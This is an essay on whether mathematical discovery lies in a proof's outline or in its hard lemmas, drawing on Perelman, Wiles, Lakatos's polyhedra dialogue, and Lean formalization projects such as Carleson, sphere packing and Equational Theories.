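To cut in the right place, we have to know what a space looks like near a pinch. The standard method is to magnify the region more and more and study the limit. This fails if the region collapses, meaning that its volume becomes negligible while its curvature stays moderate. Cao and Zhu, in *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*, call a flow on an n-dimensional space κ-noncollapsed at scale r if a ball of radius r has volume at least κrⁿ whenever the curvature in the ball is at most 1/r² and has been for a time r².

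Specialists worried about one possible limit, the product of a line with a surface called the cigar, which looks like a tube of fixed width far from its tip. Far along the tube the curvature is almost zero, yet a large ball of radius r has volume proportional to only r², because the tube does not get wider. The ball's volume divided by r³ therefore tends to zero as r grows, so no fixed κ works at every scale.

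In November 2002 Grigori Perelman posted *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, which rules out such collapse in any finite time. He defined a quantity μ(g, τ) for a shape g and a positive number τ and showed that

μ(g(0), t + r²) ≤ μ(g(t), r²),

where g(t) is the shape at time t. If smaller and smaller balls collapsed as the flow approached some finite time, the right-hand side would tend to minus infinity, so the left-hand side would too. But the left-hand side concerns only the starting shape, and t + r² stays within a bounded range, so this is impossible. Once we have the inequality, the argument takes a few lines. The new idea is the quantity μ.

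*The local entropy along Ricci flow* (2017) describes this theorem as removing the stumbling block for Hamilton's programme. Shing-Tung Yau's *Structures of Three-Manifolds* likewise credits the preprint with major ideas for carrying out the programme. Yau also compares a space-time distance that Perelman used with one from his own 1986 paper with Peter Li, so he is not neutral on that point.

This episode is weaker evidence for the hard-lemma view than the bounded-gaps case. Hamilton's strategy wasn't a short list of exact statements with one left to prove, and Perelman still had to show how to carry out the cuts. But the episode does show that a well-known plan can remain unfinished for some twenty years until someone has a new idea.

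### Fermat's Last Theorem and the gap of 1993

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People now formalizing it in Lean can start from a finished proof, but in 1986 mathematicians had only a reduction to another open problem. Cheng and McLarty (2026) describe how this reduction arose in *On the Depth of Wiles's Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Gerhard Frey used a hypothetical solution with an odd prime exponent p to build the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Jean-Pierre Serre partly proved that this curve could not be modular, meaning that its arithmetic could not match that of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Ken Ribet completed Serre's argument in 1986.

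The remaining task was to prove that all semistable elliptic curves, including Frey's, are modular. This statement is part of a conjecture that Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura made around 1955. Fermat's Last Theorem would then follow immediately, since a counterexample would give a curve that is both modular and not modular. But the reduction did not help prove modularity.

Andrew Wiles's strategy was to compare two rings, R and T. The ring R describes all the suitable ways to extend a simple piece of data about a curve, and T describes the ones that come from modular forms. If R = T, every suitable extension comes from a modular form, so the simple piece of data is enough to show that the curve is modular. Wiles usually took this data at the prime 3, where earlier work had already established modularity, and switched to the prime 5 when 3 did not work. According to Hales, that earlier work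 used a special case of the fundamental lemma that Langlands himself had proved.

Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that Nick Katz then found a gap while refereeing the paper. Rubin and Silverberg's *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* includes Wiles's statement from that December that the calculation of an upper bound for an object called the Selmer group "is not yet complete as it stands". He expected to finish it in the near future with the ideas from his lectures.

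Wiles worked on the repair alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. In October 1994, sixteen months after the announcement, he reported that he could obtain the bound by another method. Ribet writes in *Galois representations and modular forms* that this method avoided the Euler system construction Wiles had used before. Taylor and Wiles added auxiliary primes, for which the two rings were easier to compare, and then recovered R = T by a limiting argument.

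The gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an accidental test of whether an outline is enough without its hard lemma. Wiles had announced the overall strategy and specialists had written reports on it, but the theorem remained unproved because one bound was missing. Wiles knew the strategy best, yet he needed more than a year and a different method to supply the bound. He had wrongly expected his existing ideas to be enough.

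### How representative these cases are

These episodes are famous because the lemma was hard. When someone writes an outline and proves all its lemmas within a month, historians have no long wait to describe, and the published paper presents everything together. The episodes show that one lemma can delay a proof for years after its outline is known, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

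The selection also leaves out outlines that people abandoned because nobody could prove one of the lemmas, and these might support the hard-lemma view. A fairer sample would include every theorem published in a given year that depends on an unproved statement. We would record which of those statements people later proved, how long it took, and whether other proofs made them unnecessary.

### Whether a lemma's proof is just another outline

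A defender of the outline can reply that the proof of every hard lemma has its own outline. Wiles planned to compare two rings, Ngô planned to reach complicated identities as limits of simple ones, and Zhang's paper begins by sketching how to reduce his estimate to three types of sum. Even Perelman's argument is a short plan built around one inequality. If so, these mathematicians were also writing outlines, only in more detail than their predecessors.

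The description is accurate, but it applies to any proof. Each step of a lemma's proof has a proof of its own, and in Lean this continues down to inferences that the kernel checks directly. Wherever a new idea appears, a defender of the outline view can draw a more detailed outline that includes it. No historical episode could then count against the claim that discovery lies in the outline, so the claim becomes true by definition. An opponent can do the reverse and draw an outline whose only node is the theorem itself, so that all the work counts as proving a lemma.

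The proof that there is a prime larger than N shows how easily this happens. In the earlier blueprint, the number N! + 1 appeared in the statement of the factorial lemma, and so in the outline. We could instead use a vaguer lemma, that some integer above 1 is not divisible by any prime up to N. This lemma and the factor lemma still imply the theorem, but N! + 1 now appears only in the vaguer lemma's proof. The test of first appearance would then place the discovery in that proof instead of the outline, even though the mathematics is the same.

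We therefore have to fix the outline's level of detail before we look for the new idea. One workable rule is that the outline is whatever was on record when work on the lemma began. For Fermat's Last Theorem that is the reduction Ribet completed in 1986, for bounded gaps it is GPY's conditional theorem, and for a leaf lemma in a Lean project it is the blueprint as it stood that day. It would be unfair to keep adding detail until every leaf lemma is routine, because that assumes that discovery lies in the outline.

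Under this rule, lemma work is not always routine. The fundamental lemma and the modularity of semistable elliptic curves were both steps in outlines on record, and neither was routine to prove. Zhang's case is less clear because he also changed the outline, but his estimate was not routine either.

Two points still favor the outline. An outline can show why a lemma is worth proving, as Ribet's reduction did by connecting modularity to Fermat's Last Theorem, and a new outline can remove the need for a hard lemma, as Maynard's did.

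Defenders of the outline can also claim, more modestly, that the new ideas in a hard lemma's proof fit into a short plan and the rest is routine. Unlike the general reply, this claim can be false. It fits Perelman's theorem on collapse well if the plan includes the inequality for μ. Zhang's two observations take up less than a page of a paper more than 50 pages long, and Friedlander and Iwaniec checked every line in under a week. But they were experts in the methods he used, and checking a proof is easier than finding one. Friedlander also credits Zhang with several crucial innovations.

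Ngô's proof fits the claim badly. His plan to take limits works only with the support theorem, which guarantees that the comparison covers every part of the geometry. Hales calls its proof the deepest part of the argument, and Langlands found it "tremendously daunting". Someone given Ngô's plan with the support theorem left as a leaf lemma would still have faced most of the difficulty.

The hard-lemma claim also has to be narrowed, because the difficulty in these episodes was concentrated in a few lemmas rather than spread across all of them. Even excellent planners can misjudge which lemmas will be hard. Langlands gave one of the hard ones to a student, and Wiles expected to close the gap in his proof with ideas he already had. Someone who assigns the leaf lemmas of an unproved outline to others may therefore be giving them the hardest part of the problem without knowing it.

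## The case that outline and lemmas are found together

Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime gaps is hard to credit to either the outline or the lemma, because he changed both. Some would say that most new mathematics develops this way, with people proposing an outline, discovering that some of its lemmas are false when they try to prove them, and then rewriting the outline.

This view comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who studied the history of a formula about polyhedra at George Pólya's suggestion. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents that history as a dialogue between a teacher and pupils, with footnotes on what mathematicians actually did. Lakatos was writing about informal proofs and attacked philosophers who equated mathematics with formal systems, so applying his ideas to Lean blueprints extends them beyond what he wrote about.

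The teacher uses the word "proof" for a thought experiment that suggests how to break a conjecture into "subconjectures or lemmas". One pupil complains that the class is worse off, with three conjectures instead of one. The teacher admits that the argument has not established the conjecture, but points out that they now have three places to look for counterexamples. In this sense, a blueprint whose lemmas all contain `sorry` is already a proof, because people can criticize each lemma separately.

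### Cauchy's argument for Euler's formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for the polyhedra he tried, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Lakatos thinks the key step was deciding to count vertices and edges at all. A century earlier, René Descartes had written down two facts that together give the formula, but he thought in terms of angles and never combined them.

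The proof that the teacher presents goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. We imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Then we draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, and remove the triangles one by one until a single triangle is left. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, set out the three lemmas that this argument needs:

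- The stretching lemma is the statement that, after removing one face, we can stretch the surface of any polyhedron flat.
- The triangulation lemma is the statement that every diagonal we draw adds exactly one face.
- The removal lemma is the statement that each triangle we remove takes with it either one edge, or two edges and a vertex, and that we end with a single triangle.

For a cube the numbers work out as follows:

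| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face removed, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Five diagonals drawn | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Last triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the first face lowers V − E + F by 1. If the lemmas hold, no later step changes the value, so it is 2 for the original polyhedron because it is 1 for the last triangle.

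### A counterexample to one lemma

The removal lemma is false, even for the cube. Six of the ten triangles in the flat network share all their edges with neighbours. If we remove one of these first, we lose a face but no edge or vertex, so V − E + F falls to 0. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so this counterexample refutes the lemma but not the conjecture. Lakatos calls such a counterexample "local", and calls one that refutes the conjecture itself "global".

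The teacher repairs the lemma by adding the word "boundary", so that we remove only boundary triangles. A pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle, which is on the boundary, removes two edges and no vertex and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher retreats to the claim that some order of removal works. Another pupil objects that nobody has said how to find this order or shown that it exists. It does exist for a flat network without holes, but that needs its own proof. The two repairs have turned a step that looked obvious into a substantial lemma, while the theorem and the other two lemmas are unchanged.

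Whether an outline is kept or abandoned can depend on small repairs of this kind. According to one of Lakatos's footnotes, Euler noticed a similar fault in one of his own proofs and gave the proof up. Simon Lhuilier later corrected the fault with what he called a "trifling observation".

### Counterexamples to the theorem

A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0, which refutes the theorem. The frame also refutes the stretching lemma, because its surface still has a tunnel through it after we remove a face. Lhuilier published this example in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. He also described a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow, for which V − E + F = 4. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had opaque ones inside them.

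One pupil wants to surrender the conjecture and try something entirely different. Another says the hollow cube is not a polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and his footnotes show Ernest de Jonquières using it against Lhuilier's examples in 1890. A third pupil mockingly proposes to define a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem trivially true.

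We can also reinterpret an awkward object so that it fits. Johannes Kepler's star polyhedron has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so V − E + F is −6. If we count its surface as 60 triangles instead, it has 32 vertices and 90 edges, and V − E + F is 2. Or we can restrict the theorem to a class of objects that seems safe, without asking why the proof failed for the others.

The most important response here is lemma-incorporation, in which we find the lemma that the counterexample refutes and make it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame refutes the lemma that we can stretch any polyhedron flat after removing a face, so we restrict the theorem to polyhedra that we can stretch this way. The rest of the argument stays the same.

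The next counterexample in the dialogue, the crested cube, is a small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so V − E + F = 3, although it meets the new condition. This time the triangulation lemma fails. The exposed part of the large top face is a ring, and a line drawn from its outer edge to its inner edge does not cut it in two. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that no face has a hole. The version that Bağçe and Başkent give at this stage also requires that a suitable removal order exist, so the theorem's hypotheses are the three lemmas that the pupils doubted.

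The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that adding conditions to a theorem can exclude objects for which the formula holds. Suppose the front and back of the picture frame are each a single ring-shaped face instead of four mitred pieces. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, so V − E + F = 2, but the improved theorem excludes it. A more general formula can cover some of the excluded cases. If no face has a hole and the polyhedron is a single closed surface with g tunnels, then V − E + F = 2 − 2g, and the mitred frame is an ordinary example with g = 1.

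A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 1, but it does not clearly refute any of the three lemmas. Lakatos responds by looking for a hidden lemma, an unstated assumption that the proof uses. Lean prevents part of this problem, because once it has accepted the step that combines the lemmas, any counterexample to the theorem as written must also refute at least one of them. But Lean cannot determine whether a cylinder should count as a polyhedron.

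### What the finished outline leaves out

Textbooks state the conditions of the final version of Euler's theorem at the start, as part of the definitions, but mathematicians added those conditions because lemmas had failed. On Lakatos's view, the outline of the finished proof is the result of many failed attempts to prove earlier versions of the theorem, so asking whether the discovery lay in the outline or in the lemmas mistakes the finished text for a history of the discovery.

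His other main example, from analysis, supports this better than the polyhedra do. Cauchy had claimed that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel noted a counterexample:

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Every partial sum is continuous, but the limit equals φ/2 between −π and π and jumps at π. Currie (1979) explains in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* that Abel responded by restricting theorems of this kind to power series. That excluded the counterexample, along with many functions for which the theorem is true. Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found the assumption that the counterexample violated. The proof needs uniform convergence, meaning that for any desired accuracy, some fixed number of terms is enough at every point.

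The test of first appearance gives two results here. In the step from Cauchy's theorem to Seidel's correction, the idea of uniform convergence came from examining the proof, but a modern textbook puts it in the statement of the theorem, which makes it part of the outline. The earlier rule, that the outline is whatever was on record when work on a lemma began, still works, but we have to reapply it after every failure. The credit is then spread over several rounds of proposing, testing and rewriting.

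### Whether the classroom matches the history

Lakatos calls the dialogue a "rationally reconstructed" history, and critics have asked whether that is history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that actual history is often a caricature of its rational reconstructions, and mentions a line that he attributed to Galileo but seems to have made up. It defends him by arguing that one can describe what ought to have happened without falsifying what did. Currie's defence is similar. He thinks the rules for handling counterexamples should be judged on their own merits, and that Lakatos relied too heavily on their agreement with historical events.

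These replies defend Lakatos's advice to mathematicians, but they are of little help with a claim about how discoveries happen. The evidence for that claim is in his footnotes, which support him only in part. The counterexamples are real and mathematicians did argue about them, but the exchange took decades and was full of gaps. Louis Poinsot still did not know about the picture frame in 1858, and Jonquières was insisting in 1890 that Cauchy had put the formula beyond doubt. The order of events also differs from the one in Lakatos's dialogue, since Poinsot pointed out in 1809, before Cauchy's proof, that the formula fails for Kepler's star polyhedron. And Cauchy told readers to find a suitable triangle at each stage, so the mistake of removing triangles in any order is the fictional teacher's. Seidel's work on convergence is better evidence, because the counterexample came first and a study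 of the proof then produced the new condition.

### Outlines that survive unchanged

Ribet's reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem needed no revision when Wiles's first proof turned out to have a gap, and Langlands's fundamental lemma proved to be true. If many outlines need as little revision, Lakatos described only one way mathematics grows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some features of Lakatos's pattern are peculiar to polyhedra but the general pattern is not, since he found it in analysis as well. Two case studies are a small sample for a claim about all of mathematics, though, and in both of them a central concept was still vague. Currie also objects that Lakatos's book does not explain how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss got their results without the full method, which Lakatos claimed mathematicians did not use until the 1840s.

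A defender can reply that an outline that looks stable in print may have replaced several unpublished ones that failed. This is plausible, since Poincaré admitted that his flashes of certainty were often wrong. But the same reply could be made about any surviving outline, so it should count only where drafts or letters record the failures. The narrower claim, that outlines change most where the definitions are unsettled, is easier to defend. It fits Currie's description of the problem, which arises in areas where people have neither fixed axioms nor an agreed class of objects to test.

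### Who decides what to do about a counterexample

A supporter of the outline view can accept this account and still credit the planner. The picture frame does not determine the response to it, so someone had to choose between giving up, changing a definition, adding a condition and looking for a general formula, and each is a decision about the outline. Currie adds that nobody can apply Lakatos's rules mechanically, and that the method cannot start until someone has found some lemmas. He also sees no general criterion for when stretching a concept such as "polyhedron" is interesting and when it is merely annoying.

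This objection is largely right. Abel and Seidel faced the same kind of counterexample, and Seidel got further because he judged better what to do with it. But he could make that judgement only because he had studied how the proof worked. The objection shows that good planning is still needed after a lemma fails, but not that a planner can finish the outline first and leave the lemmas to people who never report back, which the claim that lemma work is routine requires.

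### How common failed lemmas should be

If Lakatos is right about discovery, false lemmas should be common in new work. A lemma that is true but very hard to prove supports the hard-lemma view instead. Blueprints of known proofs are a poor test of this, because the original authors have usually removed most of the false statements already.

The failures should also spread beyond the lemma. We can measure this by the repair radius, the number of declarations that must change if one statement in a blueprint turns out to be wrong. Limiting the removal lemma to boundary triangles changes one statement, but if we add a condition to Euler's theorem, everyone who has used the theorem must check that the condition holds in their case. Bağçe and Başkent include this check in their summary of the method, along with checking whether other proofs relied on the same hidden lemma.

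To test these predictions we need dated drafts or a blueprint's version history, because a finished blueprint usually no longer contains the lemmas that failed. We could also use logs from AI systems that revise an outline after a lemma fails, much as Lakatos described. If most lemmas in new projects survive as first stated, apart from an occasional missing hypothesis, then Lakatos's account describes exceptional cases. If false lemmas are common and often force changes to the main theorem or to several other lemmas, it will be hard to argue that the outline was finished before work on the lemmas began.

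## How routine the lemmas were in large formalization projects

If an outline leaves only routine work, contributors to a large Lean project should be able to prove its leaf lemmas without new ideas and with little expert help. Organizers of several such projects have described how the work went. Of the five projects below, only the last lacked informal proofs to work from.

| Project | Who planned or led it | Who did the lemmas | Time taken | What existed at the start |
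|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) | Terence Tao | Volunteers | A few weeks in late 2023 | A new paper with a full proof |
| Prime number theorem (PNT+) | Alex Kontorovich and Tao | 75 contributors by September 2026 | First main theorem by March 2025, with further goals after it | Proofs dating from 1896, and formal proofs in other systems |
| Carleson | Harmonic analysts in Bonn | 28 contributors | June 2024 to July 2025 | A new paper with a full proof |
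| Sphere packing in dimension 8 | Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska | A human team, then the AI agent Gauss | March 2024 to February 2026 | Viazovska's proof of 2016 |
| Equational Theories | Tao and other organizers, with no blueprint in advance | More than 50 contributors | September 2024 to April 2025 | A list of questions without proofs |

### Lemmas that came with their proofs

Tao's blueprint for the PFR project gave volunteers an informal proof of each lemma as well as its statement. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that he posted lists of open tasks on Zulip, where people claimed them first come, first served and could hand back any they were unable to finish. They also recall that contributors put significant effort in the first few days into deciding how to represent Shannon entropy in Lean. The group had to settle this question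 of definitions before it could hand out many of the lemmas.

The prime number theorem, which says that there are roughly x/log x primes up to a large number x, left even less to discover. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier formal proofs in Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that the project led by Kontorovich and Tao, which built on that paper's formalizations, had proved the theorem in Lean by March 2025. The project's next goals included an explicit bound on the error and a version for primes in arithmetic progressions.

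Some of the work was still laborious, though it took more care than invention. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* (2025) describes the difficulty of formalizing a result on counting primes, which an outside team contributed to the project while working on a different theorem. Textbooks write o(1) for a quantity that tends to zero and say that a result holds for "sufficiently large" x. To formalize such a result, the team had to specify the constants that those phrases leave unstated, so it wrote out the proof in great detail before transcribing it into Lean.

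The Carleson project shows how much work it can take to make lemmas routine for outsiders. Lennart Carleson proved in 1966 that the Fourier series of a square-integrable periodic function, which represents the function as a sum of waves, converges to it at almost every point. The project formalized a new and much more general theorem, from which Carleson's result for continuous functions follows. *Carleson operators on doubling metric measure spaces* (2025) gives the proof in forty pages written for experts. The organizers briefly tried to formalize the paper directly, then decided they needed a blueprint. Becker, van Doorn and colleagues (2024) wrote one, under the same title as the paper, that runs to more than 125 pages.

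The blueprint divides the proof into 179 lemmas. It was meant to let someone with no background in harmonic analysis understand any lemma and its proof from the text and the results it cited, without knowing how the lemma fitted into the whole. Floris van Doorn also wrote most of the statements in Lean beforehand, so most contributors had only proofs to write. They needed to know Lean and a good deal of general mathematics, but the blueprint made it unnecessary for each of them to be a specialist in harmonic analysis. Twelve of the project's fourteen core authors give a university affiliation, so it would be misleading to call them "less skilled".

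### Repairs that needed an analyst

Becker and colleagues report that the blueprint contained no serious mathematical mistakes but many small ones, most of which its writers introduced when they expanded the original paper. The formalizers usually corrected these themselves by adding a hypothesis or changing a constant, but some repairs required harmonic analysts who understood the overall strategy.

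One lemma's proof assumed that two of the "cubes" into which the argument divides the space overlap, although the hypotheses did not guarantee it. The team fixed this by assuming instead that two particular balls overlap and by increasing a constant, a solution they call non-obvious. Another proof failed for the smallest cubes and wrongly assumed that an object it constructed was always new. To repair it, the team had to change the statements of two lemmas and much of the proof.

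A third mistake concerned Hölder continuous functions, whose values at two points differ by at most a constant times a fixed power of the distance between them. The blueprint assumed that a function that satisfies this condition inside a ball and is zero outside it also satisfies the condition everywhere, with the same constant. That is true in ordinary space, but the theorem also covers spaces with gaps. If no points lie close to the ball's edge, a function can equal 1 everywhere in the ball and drop to 0 across the gap. The narrower the gap, the larger the constant has to be. The team therefore required the condition to hold on a ball of twice the radius.

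In all these cases, the repairs required few changes elsewhere, because the stronger hypotheses held wherever the project used the lemmas. The team also avoided having to update constants by hand. Until the end, it defined each lemma's constant in terms of the constants in earlier lemmas, so Lean updated the later ones automatically. The team could later replace one of the basic constants with a much smaller one without adjusting any proof.

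The planners misjudged what would make the lemmas easy. They restricted parts of the argument to finite collections of balls and cubes, hoping to spare contributors tedious proofs that various functions have well-defined integrals. According to Becker and colleagues, these non-standard arguments caused most of the inaccuracies in the first version. For one important function, the formalizers went back to the standard definition, which allows infinite values. Mathlib's treatment of norms did not cover this case, so they devised a more general notion and rewrote about 2,000 lines of a 5,000-line proof to use it. The analysis was familiar, but finding the right Lean abstraction required design work that wasn't in the blueprint.

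In their retrospective, Becker and colleagues say that in a future project they would ask a subject expert to follow the discussion closely and answer questions. In this project, van Doorn relayed questions between the formalizers and the analysts. Their recommendation fits a project in which most lemmas were routine but nobody could predict which ones would need an expert.

### What Gauss added to the sphere packing proof

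In 2016 Viazovska proved that no packing of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384, or about 25 per cent, of the space. Her proof uses a theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies that turns a suitable function into an upper bound on density. The function must be zero or negative at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. Viazovska constructed a function g that gives a bound equal to the density of the E₈ packing.

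Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the company Math Inc., describe in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* what the human team had done before Math Inc.'s AI agent, Gauss, completed the formalization. Besides the blueprint, the team had written about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions of packings and density, the statement of the main theorem, the construction of g and much of the theory of modular forms that g depends on. Seewoo Lee had largely developed the machinery for two inequalities near the end of the argument.

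An important step was still missing. The function g is a combination of two functions, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b, so we can get the transform of g by changing the sign of b. Without this fact, we cannot use Lee's second inequality to determine whether the transform is negative. On paper, the fact follows by moving paths of integration in the complex plane. But these paths touch the real line, where the functions being integrated are not defined, and the team had not yet formalized a theorem that covers paths of this shape.

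Gauss proved the missing step and everything else that remained in five days, leaving no `sorry` in the proof of the main theorem. The code grew to about 80,000 lines, and later editing reduced it to 60,000. Gauss also proved a general result about spaces of modular forms, which was mentioned in the blueprint as a natural corollary but was not strictly necessary for the main theorem.

The human team had been working for almost two years, so this is strong evidence that an AI agent can finish a detailed blueprint, including a part people had found awkward. It is much weaker evidence about discovery, because Viazovska's argument for the missing step had been available since 2016, and Hariharan and colleagues say that Gauss directly used both the blueprint and the human-written Lean code. They were still investigating how closely Gauss's proof follows the intended route, so some of its local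 arguments may differ from the ones they planned.

They also found it harder to clean up the code than to generate it. Gauss sometimes wrote proofs hundreds of lines long, separately proved that 4 = 2 + 2, or repeated special cases of results already in Mathlib. The cleanup mattered because verification was not the project's main purpose. They quote Jeremy Avigad's remark that the correctness of Viazovska's result "was never in doubt", and that the participants wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work. Those aims still required a good deal of work after Gauss had proved the last lemma.

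### How a known proof biases the evidence

The PFR volunteers' success showed that the work of translating a known proof can be divided effectively among contributors, and the other three projects extended this finding to other fields and to an AI agent. None of the four projects tested who could have found the proofs.

The bias comes partly from what contributors received, since the planners of the PFR and Carleson projects supplied proofs as well as statements. The withholding test would require giving volunteers the 179 Carleson statements without proofs and asking them to prove the lemmas, which nobody did. If volunteers had proved most of them under those conditions, the project would be good evidence for the outline view. But much of the difficult work was done before they arrived, first when the authors found the proof and again when the forty-page argument was expanded into a blueprint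 three times as long.

When a proof is already known, contributors can also be confident that nearly every lemma is true. Someone who gets stuck can look for a mistake in the Lean code or a missing detail in the text, and can ask an author what was meant. If the outline were unproved, they would also have to consider that the lemma might be false. The Carleson retrospective reports little difficulty of that kind. Its hardest cases were errors in how people had stated or explained something they already knew how to prove.

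Organizers also choose which theorems to formalize. Tao described the PFR project as short and elementary enough for him to write the blueprint before most of the Lean work. The project went quickly partly because of the choice of theorem, so we should not expect the same speed from a proof that is longer or in an area that Mathlib covers poorly.

The Carleson formalizers started with a complete proof, but they still needed specialists for some lemmas and had to revise parts of the plan. Lemmas from an unproved outline would probably need at least as much expert help.

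### Questions without known proofs

The Equational Theories Project comes closer to testing lemma work in new mathematics. It concerned magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. A law is an equation that holds for all choices of elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The participants took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second.

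Nobody had proofs to start from, so the organizers could not write a blueprint in advance. Instead, they used one to record methods as people found them. A simple rule generates every law and every pair, so listing the questions also required none of the judgement that the outline view credits to a planner. Any new idea needed to answer a question had to come from the work on that question.

Computers answered most of the questions quickly. According to Bolan and colleagues, 524 magmas with at most four elements refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Of the 8.2 million true ones, only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and the others followed from these. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed logical rules, could find a complete set of such proofs very quickly. By 16 October 2024, a few weeks after the project began, only 362 questions were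 still open, less than 0.002 per cent of the total. But the participants took until 14 April 2025 to settle these and finish the formal proofs.

Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions made for that one case. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. A much easier refutation shows what kind of idea a case can require. Consider these two laws:

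- Law A: x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y)
- Law B: x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y

In a finite magma each law implies the other, so no search through finite multiplication tables can show that A does not imply B. The counterexample is defined on the integers. Let x ◇ y be x − 1 if y > x, x + 1 if y < x, and x if y = x. Law A holds. If y > x, then x ◇ y = x − 1 and (x − 1) ◇ y = x − 2, and combining these results gives (x − 1) ◇ (x − 2) = x. The case y < x works the same way, and the case y = x is immediate. Law B fails for x = 0 and y = 1, because 0 ◇ 1 = −1, 0 ◇ (−1) = 1, and 1 ◇ 1 = 1 instead of 0.

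Anyone can check this in a minute once they have the operation, but the operation does not appear in the question. By the test of first appearance, then, the idea belongs to the proof. The person who answers the question, rather than the person who states it, makes almost all of this small discovery.

For many harder cases, the participants built an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time, following rules designed to prevent later contradictions. When two requirements clashed, they added a rule and tried again. Programs could find some of these rules, but others took "inspired" guesses, as the team calls them, which it could not fully automate. People also often made mistakes in the case analysis, and Lean and the automated provers exposed gaps that sometimes forced major revisions to the rules. For the hardest refutation, the blueprint and the Lean proof were revised together several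 times. This part of the project resembles Lakatos's account more than it resembles people carrying out someone else's plan.

Bolan and colleagues say that most of this work required only a general familiarity with abstract algebra, and that people could work on a few implications without understanding the rest. They found that language models rarely helped with the hard cases, but they used the public models of 2024 and early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

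The project's organizers chose the problem partly because it suited crowds and computers, so the proportion of easy questions was probably much higher than it would be in a list of lemmas that an expert had selected for an important conjecture. The questions were also largely independent, so failure to answer one had little effect on the rest. When the participants asked the same questions about finite magmas only, every method failed on one implication and its mirror image, which were still open in December 2025. More than 22 million other answers were unaffected. If the unanswered question had been a necessary lemma in a blueprint, the main theorem would have remained unproved, however many of the other lemmas were routine.

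## Formalization projects in which a lemma failed and the plan changed

The Liquid Tensor Experiment started because Peter Scholze did not entirely trust one of his own proofs, which is unusual for a formalization project. It is the best-documented case of people changing the plan of a difficult proof as they worked through its lemmas.

### What Scholze asked the Lean community to check

In December 2020 Scholze challenged people to formalize a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. As Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment* (2020) states it, if 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, S is a profinite set and V is a p-Banach space, then

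Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1,

where M is the space of p′-measures on S. The first of these groups, Ext¹, is zero if V always splits off as a separate summand whenever a larger space E contains V and the quotient E/V is M. The higher groups measure subtler obstructions. The calculation takes place in condensed mathematics, a framework that Clausen and Scholze developed for doing algebra with objects that carry a topology.

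A p-Banach space is a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a number λ multiplies its size by |λ|ᵖ. When p is less than 1, the unit ball may not be convex, and many standard tools of analysis rely on convexity. For example, if p = 1/2 and the point (x, y) in the plane has size √|x| + √|y|, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their midpoint has size √2.

Scholze said that he had spent much of 2019 on the proof and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had checked its details. Study groups on condensed mathematics had stopped before reaching it. He still had small doubts, and he thought the theorem was important enough to justify removing them, because the use of condensed mathematics in real analysis depended on it.

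### Which half was hard

In *liquid tensor experiment*, Commelin (2021) announced on Zulip that he, Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had formalized the statement of the goal. He saw two independent strands of work. One was to prove Theorem 9.4 of Scholze's lecture notes, a technical estimate that contained the part Scholze was unsure about. The other was to deduce the theorem about Ext groups from Theorem 9.4.

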